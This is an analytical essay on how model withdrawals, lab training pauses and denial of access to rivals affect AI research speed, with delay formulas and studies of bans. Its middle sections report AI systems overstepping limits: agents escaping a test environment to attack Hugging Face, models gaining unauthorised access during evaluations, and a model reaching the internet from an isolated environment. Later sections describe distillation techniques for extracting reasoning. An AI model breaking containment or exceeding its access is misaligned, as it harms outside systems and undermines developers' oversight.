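Anthropic could sort its own staff by nationality much more easily than it could sort its customers, since an employer has to know who is entitled to work for it. The licence requirement did not stop an American researcher in San Francisco from using Mythos 5 to write code for the next model. It is unclear whether Anthropic divided internal access by nationality. Shortly after the order, Financial Express' *Claude Fable's Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* noted that the company had not commented on the matter.

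Fortune (2026) reported the day after the order that it covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. They were barred from using Mythos 5 for two weeks, until Lutnick's letter of 26 June, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted until 30 June. They could still work with Opus 4.8, because the order named only the other two models.

How many people this affected is unclear, because the letter's term, "foreign person", may cover fewer people than Anthropic's "foreign nationals". Rozenshtein explains that a control on the weights would apply to employees who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents. On that reading, a foreign researcher with a green card could have continued working as before.

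Financial Express listed senior people who might have lost access, including the chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, and the researchers Jan Leike and Andrej Karpathy. The list is partly guesswork. It includes the chief financial officer because of his Indian origin, which does not establish his citizenship. It also gives Karpathy's immigration status as EB-1, a category that leads to permanent residence, so the order may not have applied to him.

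Published accounts of the effect on research contain predictions but no measurements. Frenkel and Swanson wrote that the controls could have caused significant problems for technology development at Anthropic. Rozenshtein warned that a bar might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government. A commentator quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* thought a blunt restriction could split teams and push people towards less visible workarounds.

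Outsiders can partly check the prediction about the fix. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days, and for 14 of those days its foreign staff were not allowed to use Mythos 5. The restriction did not prevent the fix, though it may have delayed it. But the fix was urgent, and managers presumably assigned their best available people to it. Ordinary research would not have had that priority, so the quick fix is only weak evidence that other work was unaffected.

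Rozenshtein worried more about hiring. He argued that in the long term, such controls would make it very difficult for American developers to secure foreign talent. This could matter more than two weeks of lost access, because a researcher who takes a job elsewhere does not come back when the order ends. However, every American developer has faced the same risk since June, so a researcher who wanted to avoid it would have to leave American frontier labs altogether. A single short episode may not make many people do that.

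### How many days a lost model costs

Suppose a model makes research *s* times as fast as it would be with the best model that remains. (This *s* is a ratio of speeds, unrelated to the share of compute for safety research in the earlier equation.) If researchers lose the model for *t* days, they complete in that time what they would otherwise have completed in *t*/*s* days. They therefore fall behind by

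delay = *t* − *t*/*s* = *t*(1 − 1/*s*)

Losing the model for 18 days sets research back by about 1.6 days at *s* = 1.1 and by 9 days at *s* = 2. Because *s* compares the model with the fallback rather than with having no AI, a developer may depend heavily on AI and still have an *s* close to 1 if its second-best model is nearly as useful as its best.

The most direct evidence on *s* for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is the study of pull requests described earlier, which ruled out a gain of more than about 2.5 points. If each point means 1% more speed, which is a rough assumption, *s* was at most 1.025 and the 18 days delayed Anthropic's work by at most about 11 hours. But Anthropic's researchers do different work from the programmers in the study and had presumably used Fable 5 for longer.

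If research sped up in proportion to the two models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, *s* would be higher, at 1.16 (80.0 ÷ 69.2). The pull-request study gives good reason to doubt this, because the same difference in scores produced no visible difference in output.

Reports of how much research AI carries out do not give *s* directly. Suppose that, with the older model, researchers spend a share *p* of their time on work that the newer model can speed up, and that the newer model makes this work *k* times as fast. Everything else takes as long as before. Then

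*s* = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

and the delay is *tp*(1 − 1/*k*). If *p* is a quarter and *k* is 2, *s* is about 1.14, and 18 days without the model cost 2.25 days. If the newer model did that quarter of the work instantly, *s* would still be only 1.33. To reach *s* = 2, the newer model would have to eliminate at least half of the time that research takes with the older one. Some of that time goes on waiting for experiments to finish, which a better programming assistant does little to shorten. A twofold difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 therefore seems very unlikely.

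The table below applies the formula to the June order. The last column shows the result if a third of the research staff lost the model for 14 days. The one-third figure is invented because the real share is unknown.

| Value of *s* | What would produce it | Delay if all researchers lose the model for 18 days | Delay if a third lose it for 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.025 | The most that the pull-request study allows | 0.4 days | 0.1 days |
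| 1.1 | An illustrative value | 1.6 days | 0.4 days |
| 1.16 | Research speeds up in line with SWE-Bench Pro scores | 2.4 days | 0.6 days |
| 1.33 | A quarter of research time disappears | 4.5 days | 1.2 days |
| 2 | Half of research time disappears | 9 days | 2.3 days |

These numbers are based on the assumption that everyone affected loses the model together and regains it together, and that *s* does not change in between. The last column also requires that each researcher contributes equally and that nobody has to wait for a colleague who lost access. Most importantly, progress in the formula is proportional to how fast researchers work. If they are already waiting for chips, slower coding delays progress less than the formula implies. They can also postpone the tasks that most need the missing model, which reduces the delay further, but changing tools takes time, which increases it.

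The formula also assumes that losing a day of research now delays later capabilities by a full day. If research capacity doubles every year, as assumed earlier, a capability that was a year away would arrive late by only about half the figure in the table. If models substantially speed up the development of their successors, the delay would be somewhat longer, because delaying one model also delays the help it would have given with the next.

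### When laboratories halted their own work

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then halted some work that the June order against Anthropic had not affected.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped inference with frontier models on its research computers wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold after that. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, Fortune (2026) reported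 that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing.

By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the critical level of hacking ability on its own risk scale. OpenAI imposed stricter security requirements on work with Astra, and on 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to meet them. It moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure environments first, so capability research waited longer.

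An AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, described the largest run as the one that would produce Astra. OpenAI's later account, *Path to Astra* (2026), says instead that the company had held back larger runs for future versions of Astra, and that it restarted the large frontier run on 28 August. If so, the longest hold delayed the successors of a model that already existed. The two-week pause affected Astra itself, because it covered some of Astra's training. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

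OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". It doesn't say how many days it lost, and it has an interest in showing that it makes sacrifices for safety. But the claim is believable because these measures stopped training and some internal use at the same time. A model awaiting its last round of reinforcement learning could have been delayed by the full two weeks. For a capability a year away, even a complete two-week halt to research would cause a delay of only about one week, again assuming that capacity doubles every year.

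The new safeguards attract much less attention than the pause, but they may delay OpenAI more because their small effect is permanent. The company now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. If half of OpenAI's research compute goes on such inference, the same research needs 10% more compute in total. With a fixed number of chips, the square-root rule implies that research would move at about 95% of the pace it otherwise would, and the company would lose about 17 days over a year. This is only an illustration, and the overhead may fall as monitoring improves.

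Anthropic's halts were narrower. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, the company paused external hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic published a review of its response, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

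Training can continue in the remaining environments during a halt like this, so the setback depends on what the model could have learned only in the risky ones. The pause in evaluations could also delay a release without slowing training.

Anthropic had been diverting staff from other work since early April. Gizmodo reports that the company moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic said this effort took precedence over other work, "including research", where necessary. The engineers were not researchers, and outsiders don't know how much research Anthropic set aside. Still, the diversion began months before the summer's incidents and could have slowed Anthropic more than the 18-day withdrawal did.

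OpenAI's second pause was shorter than its first but broader. In September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access, and OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal inference with its frontier models. Both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October.

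Halting internal inference stopped OpenAI from using its best models as research tools and from training new ones. If its researchers had to fall back on weaker models for all 11 days, they lost one day of work at *s* = 1.1 and five and a half at *s* = 2, not counting the effect of the halt in training. Together, OpenAI's two pauses stopped reinforcement learning on its most advanced models for about 25 of the 92 days from July to September, though the two did not cover exactly the same work.

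Even then, OpenAI kept using its computers. It had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments, which took what Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* calls a vast amount of computing power. After the July incident, OpenAI had kept a few services connected to the internet for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. OpenAI therefore put some of the chips and staff that might have advanced capabilities to work on security, which it would have had to improve at some point anyway. To that extent, the pause brought forward work that might have interrupted development later.

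The pause also led OpenAI to train its frontier models without internet access, which it intends to keep doing until it considers its safeguards adequate. This may slow how quickly models learn to use live websites, unless engineers can build realistic substitutes. Neither the size of this effect nor the total delay from the two pauses is public.

### Releases that companies held back

When a company delays a release, its researchers still have the model and can keep training the next one. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 and later delayed GPT-4 for seven months of testing. According to the newsletter mtslive, the August announcement was the first in which the company restricted further training and internal use.

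GPT-5.6 is a recent example of a delayed release. On 26 June, OpenAI said it would give a preview to selected partners approved by the government and make the model more widely available in the coming weeks. Wingrove and Metz report that the administration had requested this. The same day, the government let some companies have Mythos 5 back (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

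Six weeks later, OpenAI published its warning about Astra. In the company's own tests, Astra was significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding security flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI must have done at least some of its work on Astra while GPT-5.6 was on limited release or shortly afterwards. The restriction might have delayed Astra, but it is hard to see how, because it applied to GPT-5.6's customers and did not restrict OpenAI's researchers or training runs.

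Anthropic's experience with Mythos was similar. In April the company said it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. In June it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which The Indian Express describes as built on the same class of model. Anthropic gave up two months of public sales but could keep working on the models that followed.

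## Does denying access slow rival developers?

An AI developer's engineers can use a competitor's model as a tool, for example to write code or plan experiments. The developer can also train its own model on the competitor's outputs, which is called distillation. A company that refuses a rival access to its model hopes to prevent both uses. Even if it succeeds, it extends its own lead without slowing frontier development.

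### A competitor's model as a tool

The formula used earlier for the June withdrawal also gives a rival's delay. Here *s* is the speed-up from the lost model over the best model the rival can still use. A rival that loses access for a year falls behind by 9 days if *s* is 1.025 and by 33 days if *s* is 1.1.

A developer with strong models of its own should have an *s* close to 1. In late July 2025, Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using its coding tools. Anthropic kept access open for safety tests and for comparing the two companies' models. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so the cut-off came too late to affect it much, and OpenAI's engineers could use their own company's coding models instead.

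In June 2025, with less than five days' notice, Anthropic sharply reduced access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool company that OpenAI was expected to buy. Anthropic restored access after OpenAI's purchase fell through and another company bought Windsurf in July. Windsurf's customers lost a popular model for some weeks, but there is no sign that this slowed OpenAI's research.

Chinese developers have more to lose, because no leading American company officially serves them. If they lost every American model, they would have to fall back on Chinese ones, so *s* would be higher than it was for OpenAI. But people in China get around the ban. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that American models are popular among Chinese researchers and company experts, who reach them through overseas proxies, and that the Chinese authorities implicitly tolerate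 this.

Debate about Chinese access focuses on distillation and tends to neglect the use of models as tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build its internal training infrastructure and advance its research on model design and reinforcement learning. This would have helped Alibaba even if it had trained on none of Claude's answers.

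### How distillation works

Distillation trains a small, cheap model (the student) on the answers of a large one (the teacher). It is a common and legitimate technique that developers use on their own models. A rival can also distill another developer's model without access to its weights.

The rival first needs access, through ordinary accounts or, if the vendor bars it, through resellers and false accounts. It then writes prompts that make the model use the skill it wants to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request looks harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

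A model's reasoning is often more valuable than its answer because it gives the student model a method to imitate, so developers try to hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to take a finished answer and write out the reasoning that might have led to it. Anthropic also says Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering.

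After discarding poor answers, the rival trains the student to reproduce the rest. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the text pieces *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the next piece of the teacher's answer, having seen the prompt and the answer so far. If the student gives that piece a probability of 10%, it adds 2.3 to the loss. At 90%, it adds only 0.1. Over many examples, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

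A developer distilling its own model can use the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next piece of text. An outsider usually sees only the piece the teacher produced, so it learns less from each answer and needs more of them.

The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, by creating tasks or grading the student's attempts. The student then trains on its own attempts, so it can learn things that never appeared in the teacher's answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader.

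Distillation trains a rival's model to imitate the outputs of another model, the teacher. The rival does not get the teacher's weights, its design or the methods used to build it, and the rival's model may lack skills that none of the prompts called for. According to Anthropic, the teacher's safeguards are also unlikely to carry over.

Distillation also cannot replace the rest of training. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. If each answer contained 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be about 300 billion. Alibaba said it trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 120 times as many. The copied answers may be far more useful per token than ordinary web text, but they help only a company that has already trained a capable model and has the chips to train it further.

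A developer that distills a rival's model also has to wait for that model to be released, but it can start soon afterwards. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax would still have had to collect the model's answers, train on them and test the result. A developer that relied on distillation alone would therefore stay behind, though not necessarily by much.

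### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

Most accusations of distillation are hard to verify, but in 2026 Elon Musk admitted during cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). By August, SpaceX owned xAI and had just bought Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers.

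OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* cites Musk's admission as a reason to end Cursor's access. On 28 August, OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, the latest its contract allowed, and said it would supply no new models before then.

Cursor could have managed without OpenAI. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Anthropic promised to keep adding computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports that users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts to some of Cursor's features.

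OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that on 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and get the GPT-6 family, including Astra.

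If OpenAI kept to its August plan until then, Cursor went about three months without OpenAI's newest models. There is no evidence that this slowed xAI, which had its own models and could use Claude. The threat did get OpenAI an agreement with stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company has explained how these protections work, and a contractual ban on distillation helps only if OpenAI can detect a breach.

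### Keeping Chinese developers out

OpenAI did not officially support users in China, but many developers there could reach its models until July 2024, when it began blocking their traffic. Chinese companies competed to sign up the customers it had turned away. Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese businesses through its cloud.

About six months later, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model then on sale. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, though they acknowledged that their web data might contain text written by AI. Depending on which company is right, the block either failed to keep OpenAI's outputs from DeepSeek or succeeded but made little difference to R1.

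Anthropic already refused to serve companies in China, but their subsidiaries could buy access from places such as Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any company more than half owned by companies from China or another unsupported country, wherever it operated. An Anthropic executive estimated the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

Five months later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fake accounts. Another report in September 2026 named at least seven Chinese developers. The table gives the main figures from both reports.

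| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No comparable figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June to July |

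Distillation may not have grown as fast as the table suggests, because Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. Its estimates for Alibaba changed within months. Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that a June letter from Anthropic had put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges since April, through almost 25,000 accounts. Either the traffic rose enormously after the period covered by the letter, or Anthropic had initially missed much of it. Both explanations suggest that enforcement was weak.

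Closing accounts does little when there is a large supply of new ones. Anthropic describes commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude through networks of false accounts, spread across Anthropic's own API and other companies' clouds. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it.

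A vendor can look for accounts with unusually heavy use, but a rival can avoid this check by spreading its requests across many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba sent almost 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, these requests came from real customers of Moonshot's Kimi models. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded them to Claude, passed off the replies as Kimi's and used them for training. Requests from real customers are even harder to detect because they look like ordinary use.

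Some developers may not need accounts to train on a model's outputs. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's claim that SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. Anthropic cannot recall transcripts once others have copies.

Stronger defences can sometimes deter a distiller. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to distil the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced public model, but found the safeguards too difficult to get past and turned to distilling the older Opus 4.6 instead. If so, the safeguards protected the skills Anthropic was most worried about.

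### How good is the evidence of distillation?

Almost all these figures come from Anthropic, which has political and commercial reasons to publicise them. It supports export controls on chips, and cheap rivals threaten its prices. Its February report says it identified the developers from internet addresses, payment patterns and other traces, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's (2026) testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, says OpenAI and Google have documented similar campaigns. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have invented the problem, but outsiders cannot check whether it identified the developers correctly without its logs.

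The accused companies have said little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies named in February had responded publicly. Alibaba had no comment on the June letter, and Moonshot declined to comment on the September report. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the general accusation, saying it had "no factual or legal basis".

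Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, a model announced on 16 July 2026. K3's open weights allowed outsiders to look for evidence themselves. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, tested how K3 described itself, and that a significant share of its answers identified it as Claude.

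Greenblatt's result is good evidence that K3's training data contained text from Claude. It doesn't show how much the text improved K3, or how Moonshot got it, since some could have come from the open web or data vendors. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the accusation, and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

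The dates make it less likely that Fable 5 contributed much to K3. Because of the June withdrawal, Fable 5 had been open to the public for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced K3. That might be long enough to collect Fable 5's answers for a late round of training, but not to build K3 around them. Older Claude models are more likely sources because they had been available for much longer. The withdrawal halved the time any rival had to copy Fable 5 by mid-July, but Anthropic could do this only by cutting off everyone's access.

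### What the gap can tell us

If denying access slows rivals, the effect might show in how far they trail the leaders. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Chan testified in April 2026 that China lagged by "several months or more".

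These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A comparison of open and closed models includes American open-weight models, which no American company was trying to hold back, and excludes closed Chinese models. The gap in one kind of task, such as hacking, can also be larger or smaller than the average across many kinds. All the estimates predate the models of summer 2026. When K3 came out, it beat Opus 4.8 on some tests but trailed Fable 5.

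Restrictions may be slowing rival developers even when the gap stays the same, because other factors can offset their effect. Suppose Chinese developers trail by seven months in both January and December. During the year, chip controls set them back three months, while their own research, smuggled chips and distillation each helped them recover one. Suppose also that enforcement against false accounts halved their gains from distillation. Without that enforcement, distillation would have helped them recover two months, and they would have ended the year six months behind instead of seven.

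All these influences could have contributed to K3. Kratsios said that Moonshot had bought servers with restricted Nvidia chips, used others in Thailand, and distilled American models. Moonshot's researchers also contributed their own ideas, including, according to Chan, a way to cut the compute and memory its models need to handle long texts. Nobody outside the company can say how many months each of these saved.

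A more informative test would compare skills that rivals could copy with skills they could not. Such a test is possible because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. If distillation is important, Chinese models should have fallen further behind on skills that only Mythos had than on skills that the publicly available Opus models had. The test would be imperfect because the withheld skills may be harder to develop by any method.

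### Can denial preserve a lead?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the United States cannot stay ahead by denying its technology to others. Three years of tightening controls on chips did not produce a lasting lead. Chinese developers came close to the frontier at much lower cost, and Graylin and Rosenwasser suspect the controls helped them do so by forcing China to build a cheaper supply chain of its own. They think refusing access to models will have the same effect, because users abroad will see American models as unreliable and turn to open-weight ones, most of them Chinese.

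Some evidence for this reaction comes from the chip market. According to Chan, domestic suppliers had nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. He expects the controls to have slowed China's AI development in the short term while accelerating its chip industry in the longer term.

Graylin and Rosenwasser's evidence about models is less convincing. They note that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But people often choose a model because it is cheap, so these figures are little evidence of whether Chinese developers are catching up in capability. They also present Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 as a response to the June order. The order may have influenced the release's timing and marketing, but it cannot explain the model's capability, because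 Z.ai could not have trained the model in a few days.

Anthropic, by contrast, argues that China's progress depends significantly on capabilities taken from American models through distillation, and that observers who overlook this wrongly conclude that chip controls don't work. Large-scale distillation also requires chips, so in its view chip controls limit that too.

This may be true, but it makes the policy difficult to test, because Anthropic can credit the controls if the gap widens and blame distillation if it narrows. To support its argument, Anthropic would need an estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would be without American outputs, which it has not provided. Chan favours preventing distillation but thinks it can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain China's progress. He cites Chinese developers' published research, which American researchers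 recognise as innovative.

Chan makes a better argument that denial preserves a lead, but it is more about chips than access to models. He says chip controls and a shortage of capital have limited Chinese developers' compute. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone. A shortage of chips slows a rival's experiments, training runs and service to customers. Losing access to Claude removes only one tool and one source of training data, and a rival can often regain both through a proxy.

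Refusing rivals access to a model therefore probably slows them a little, and chip controls probably slow them more. A Chinese developer that must buy access through resellers, disguise its requests and replace closed accounts spends time and money that an ordinary customer does not. But the volumes Anthropic reports suggest that this is a manageable nuisance for a large company.

Either the United States or China could enforce limits on access more strictly. Eastland reports that two American senators planned an amendment to sanction Chinese companies that improperly use American models' outputs for training. Such sanctions would put a company's other business at risk as well as its accounts. MacCarthy writes that the Chinese authorities have recently told users to remove and avoid Anthropic's models, citing security flaws. If China enforced that instruction, it might keep its own researchers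 away from Claude more effectively than Anthropic has.

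## What do users do when a model is cut off?

A large company that loses access to Claude can pay resellers and keep replacing closed accounts. Most users would not go to that trouble. They can wait for the model to return, use an older model from the same developer, switch to another supplier, or reach the same model by another route, such as a reseller, a cloud platform or a connection through another country.

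The developer keeps customers who wait for the model to return or use another of its models, but loses revenue when customers switch to a rival. The cut-off fails to stop users who find another way to reach the model, though they may have to spend time and money to do so.

The best choice depends on how long the cut-off lasts. Suppose a company loses *a* dollars a day without the model and *b* dollars a day with a substitute, and adapting its software to the substitute costs *C* dollars once. Switching pays if the cut-off lasts longer than

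*C* / (*a* − *b*) days

If a customer loses $1,000 a day by waiting and $200 a day after switching, and switching has a one-off cost of $20,000, it breaks even after 25 days. Someone who types questions into a chat window has almost nothing to adapt and can switch within minutes. A bank that has tested its software with one model might do better to wait several weeks, if it knew the model was coming back. In June 2026 nobody knew whether Fable 5 would come back, but customers could use Opus 4.8 immediately, and most seem to have stayed with Anthropic.

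### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Italians got the service back on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Neighbouring countries kept ChatGPT throughout, so economists could compare Italian programmers with similar programmers abroad. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

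*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Its main measure was software releases, the versions that programmers publish for others to install. Users who named an employer or other organisation had about a 2.4% chance of publishing a release on a given day. For the Italians in this group, that chance fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban. There was no significant difference over the next three working days. The paper also found no significant effect on users who named no organisation, or on its three other measures of activity.

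Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the Italians had lost time looking for ways around the ban. On the first working day after it began, searches in Italy for VPNs, services that route a connection through another place, jumped by about 50 points on Google's 100-point search index, then fell back over the next three days. Use of a harder-to-block form of Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week. These figures fit the explanation, but they cover the whole country and don't show how many programmers got back to ChatGPT.

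A year later, the two economists replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. It covered over 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days before the ban and four after it began. They found no significant effect on output overall, although the chance that an Italian user closed an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day fell by about a third. Among users with newer accounts, the chance of producing anything on a given day, normally about 23%, rose by about two percentage points during the ban. The economists suggest that ChatGPT at that time often gave wrong answers to programming questions, and that beginners struggled to spot them.

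Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, dispute this. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Output fell by 6.4% during the ban, and programmers' use of languages new to them fell by 8.4%. Less experienced programmers lost the most output, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that they gained. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short a period to judge, because software goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback.

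The studies may disagree partly because they measure output differently, and not only because they differ in length. Kreitmeir and Raschky's estimate for all users is compatible with anything from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9% in the chance of producing something on a given day. Bonabi and colleagues' estimate, a fall of 6.4%, is outside that range. But a programmer who still works every day and writes less would lower Bonabi and colleagues' measure without changing Kreitmeir and Raschky's. Over Bonabi and colleagues' longer study period, the loss has more time to build up, but unrelated events in each country also have more time to distort the comparison. Their study is still the better guide to a ban lasting weeks. The two papers contradict each other on beginners, so neither result looks secure.

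If the 6.4% figure is right, the average programmer lost about 1.3 days of work over the four-week ban (20 working days). Programmers who used ChatGPT must have lost more, because the average includes those who never did. But they could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding tool that also ran on OpenAI's technology.

By June 2026, the models and their alternatives were both far more capable. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* detected no loss of output when Fable 5's users went back to Opus 4.8. Its records of who used which model seem reliable, because in a check of 200 pull requests, the model named in the description matched the one in the saved code in 96% to 99% of cases. The two episodes suggest that users lose little when the next-best model is nearly as good, however capable the missing one is.

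### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in some countries, including China and Russia. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether this kept scientists there from using it. The researchers had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals by their wording, such as ChatGPT's overuse of words like "delve". They then ran the classifier on preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before a journal publishes them.

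By August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major legal alternative in China, did not open to the general public until the end of that month. Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science. They point to a market that emerged soon after ChatGPT's launch, where people could buy accounts or reach the service through intermediaries.

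Chinese scientists may have wanted help with English more than others did, in which case their use could have been even higher without the restrictions. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still about two percentage points higher in countries without legal access. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out, because over 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China. The test therefore largely compares China with its neighbours, whose scientists may differ from Chinese ones in other ways.

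The study found no significant difference between restricted and unrestricted countries in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. This is weak evidence that the restrictions failed from the start, because the classifier also flagged between 2% and 4.5% of preprints from before the launch. With that error rate, it would probably have missed a real difference while few scientists were using ChatGPT.

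The study also looks at polishing abstracts, which is particularly hard to prevent because it takes only a few minutes and a whole laboratory can share one account. A company that sends a model thousands of requests a day needs a dependable connection, and would lose much more if the vendor closed its account. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported suggest that large, determined companies can get around a cutoff too, but smaller ones might give up.

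### Programs that keep running

A cut-off affects people who use AI to write software differently from people who run finished software. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, examined automated trading on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Some trading bots profit from price differences between markets. Others place trades just before and after someone else's order to profit from the price movement it causes.

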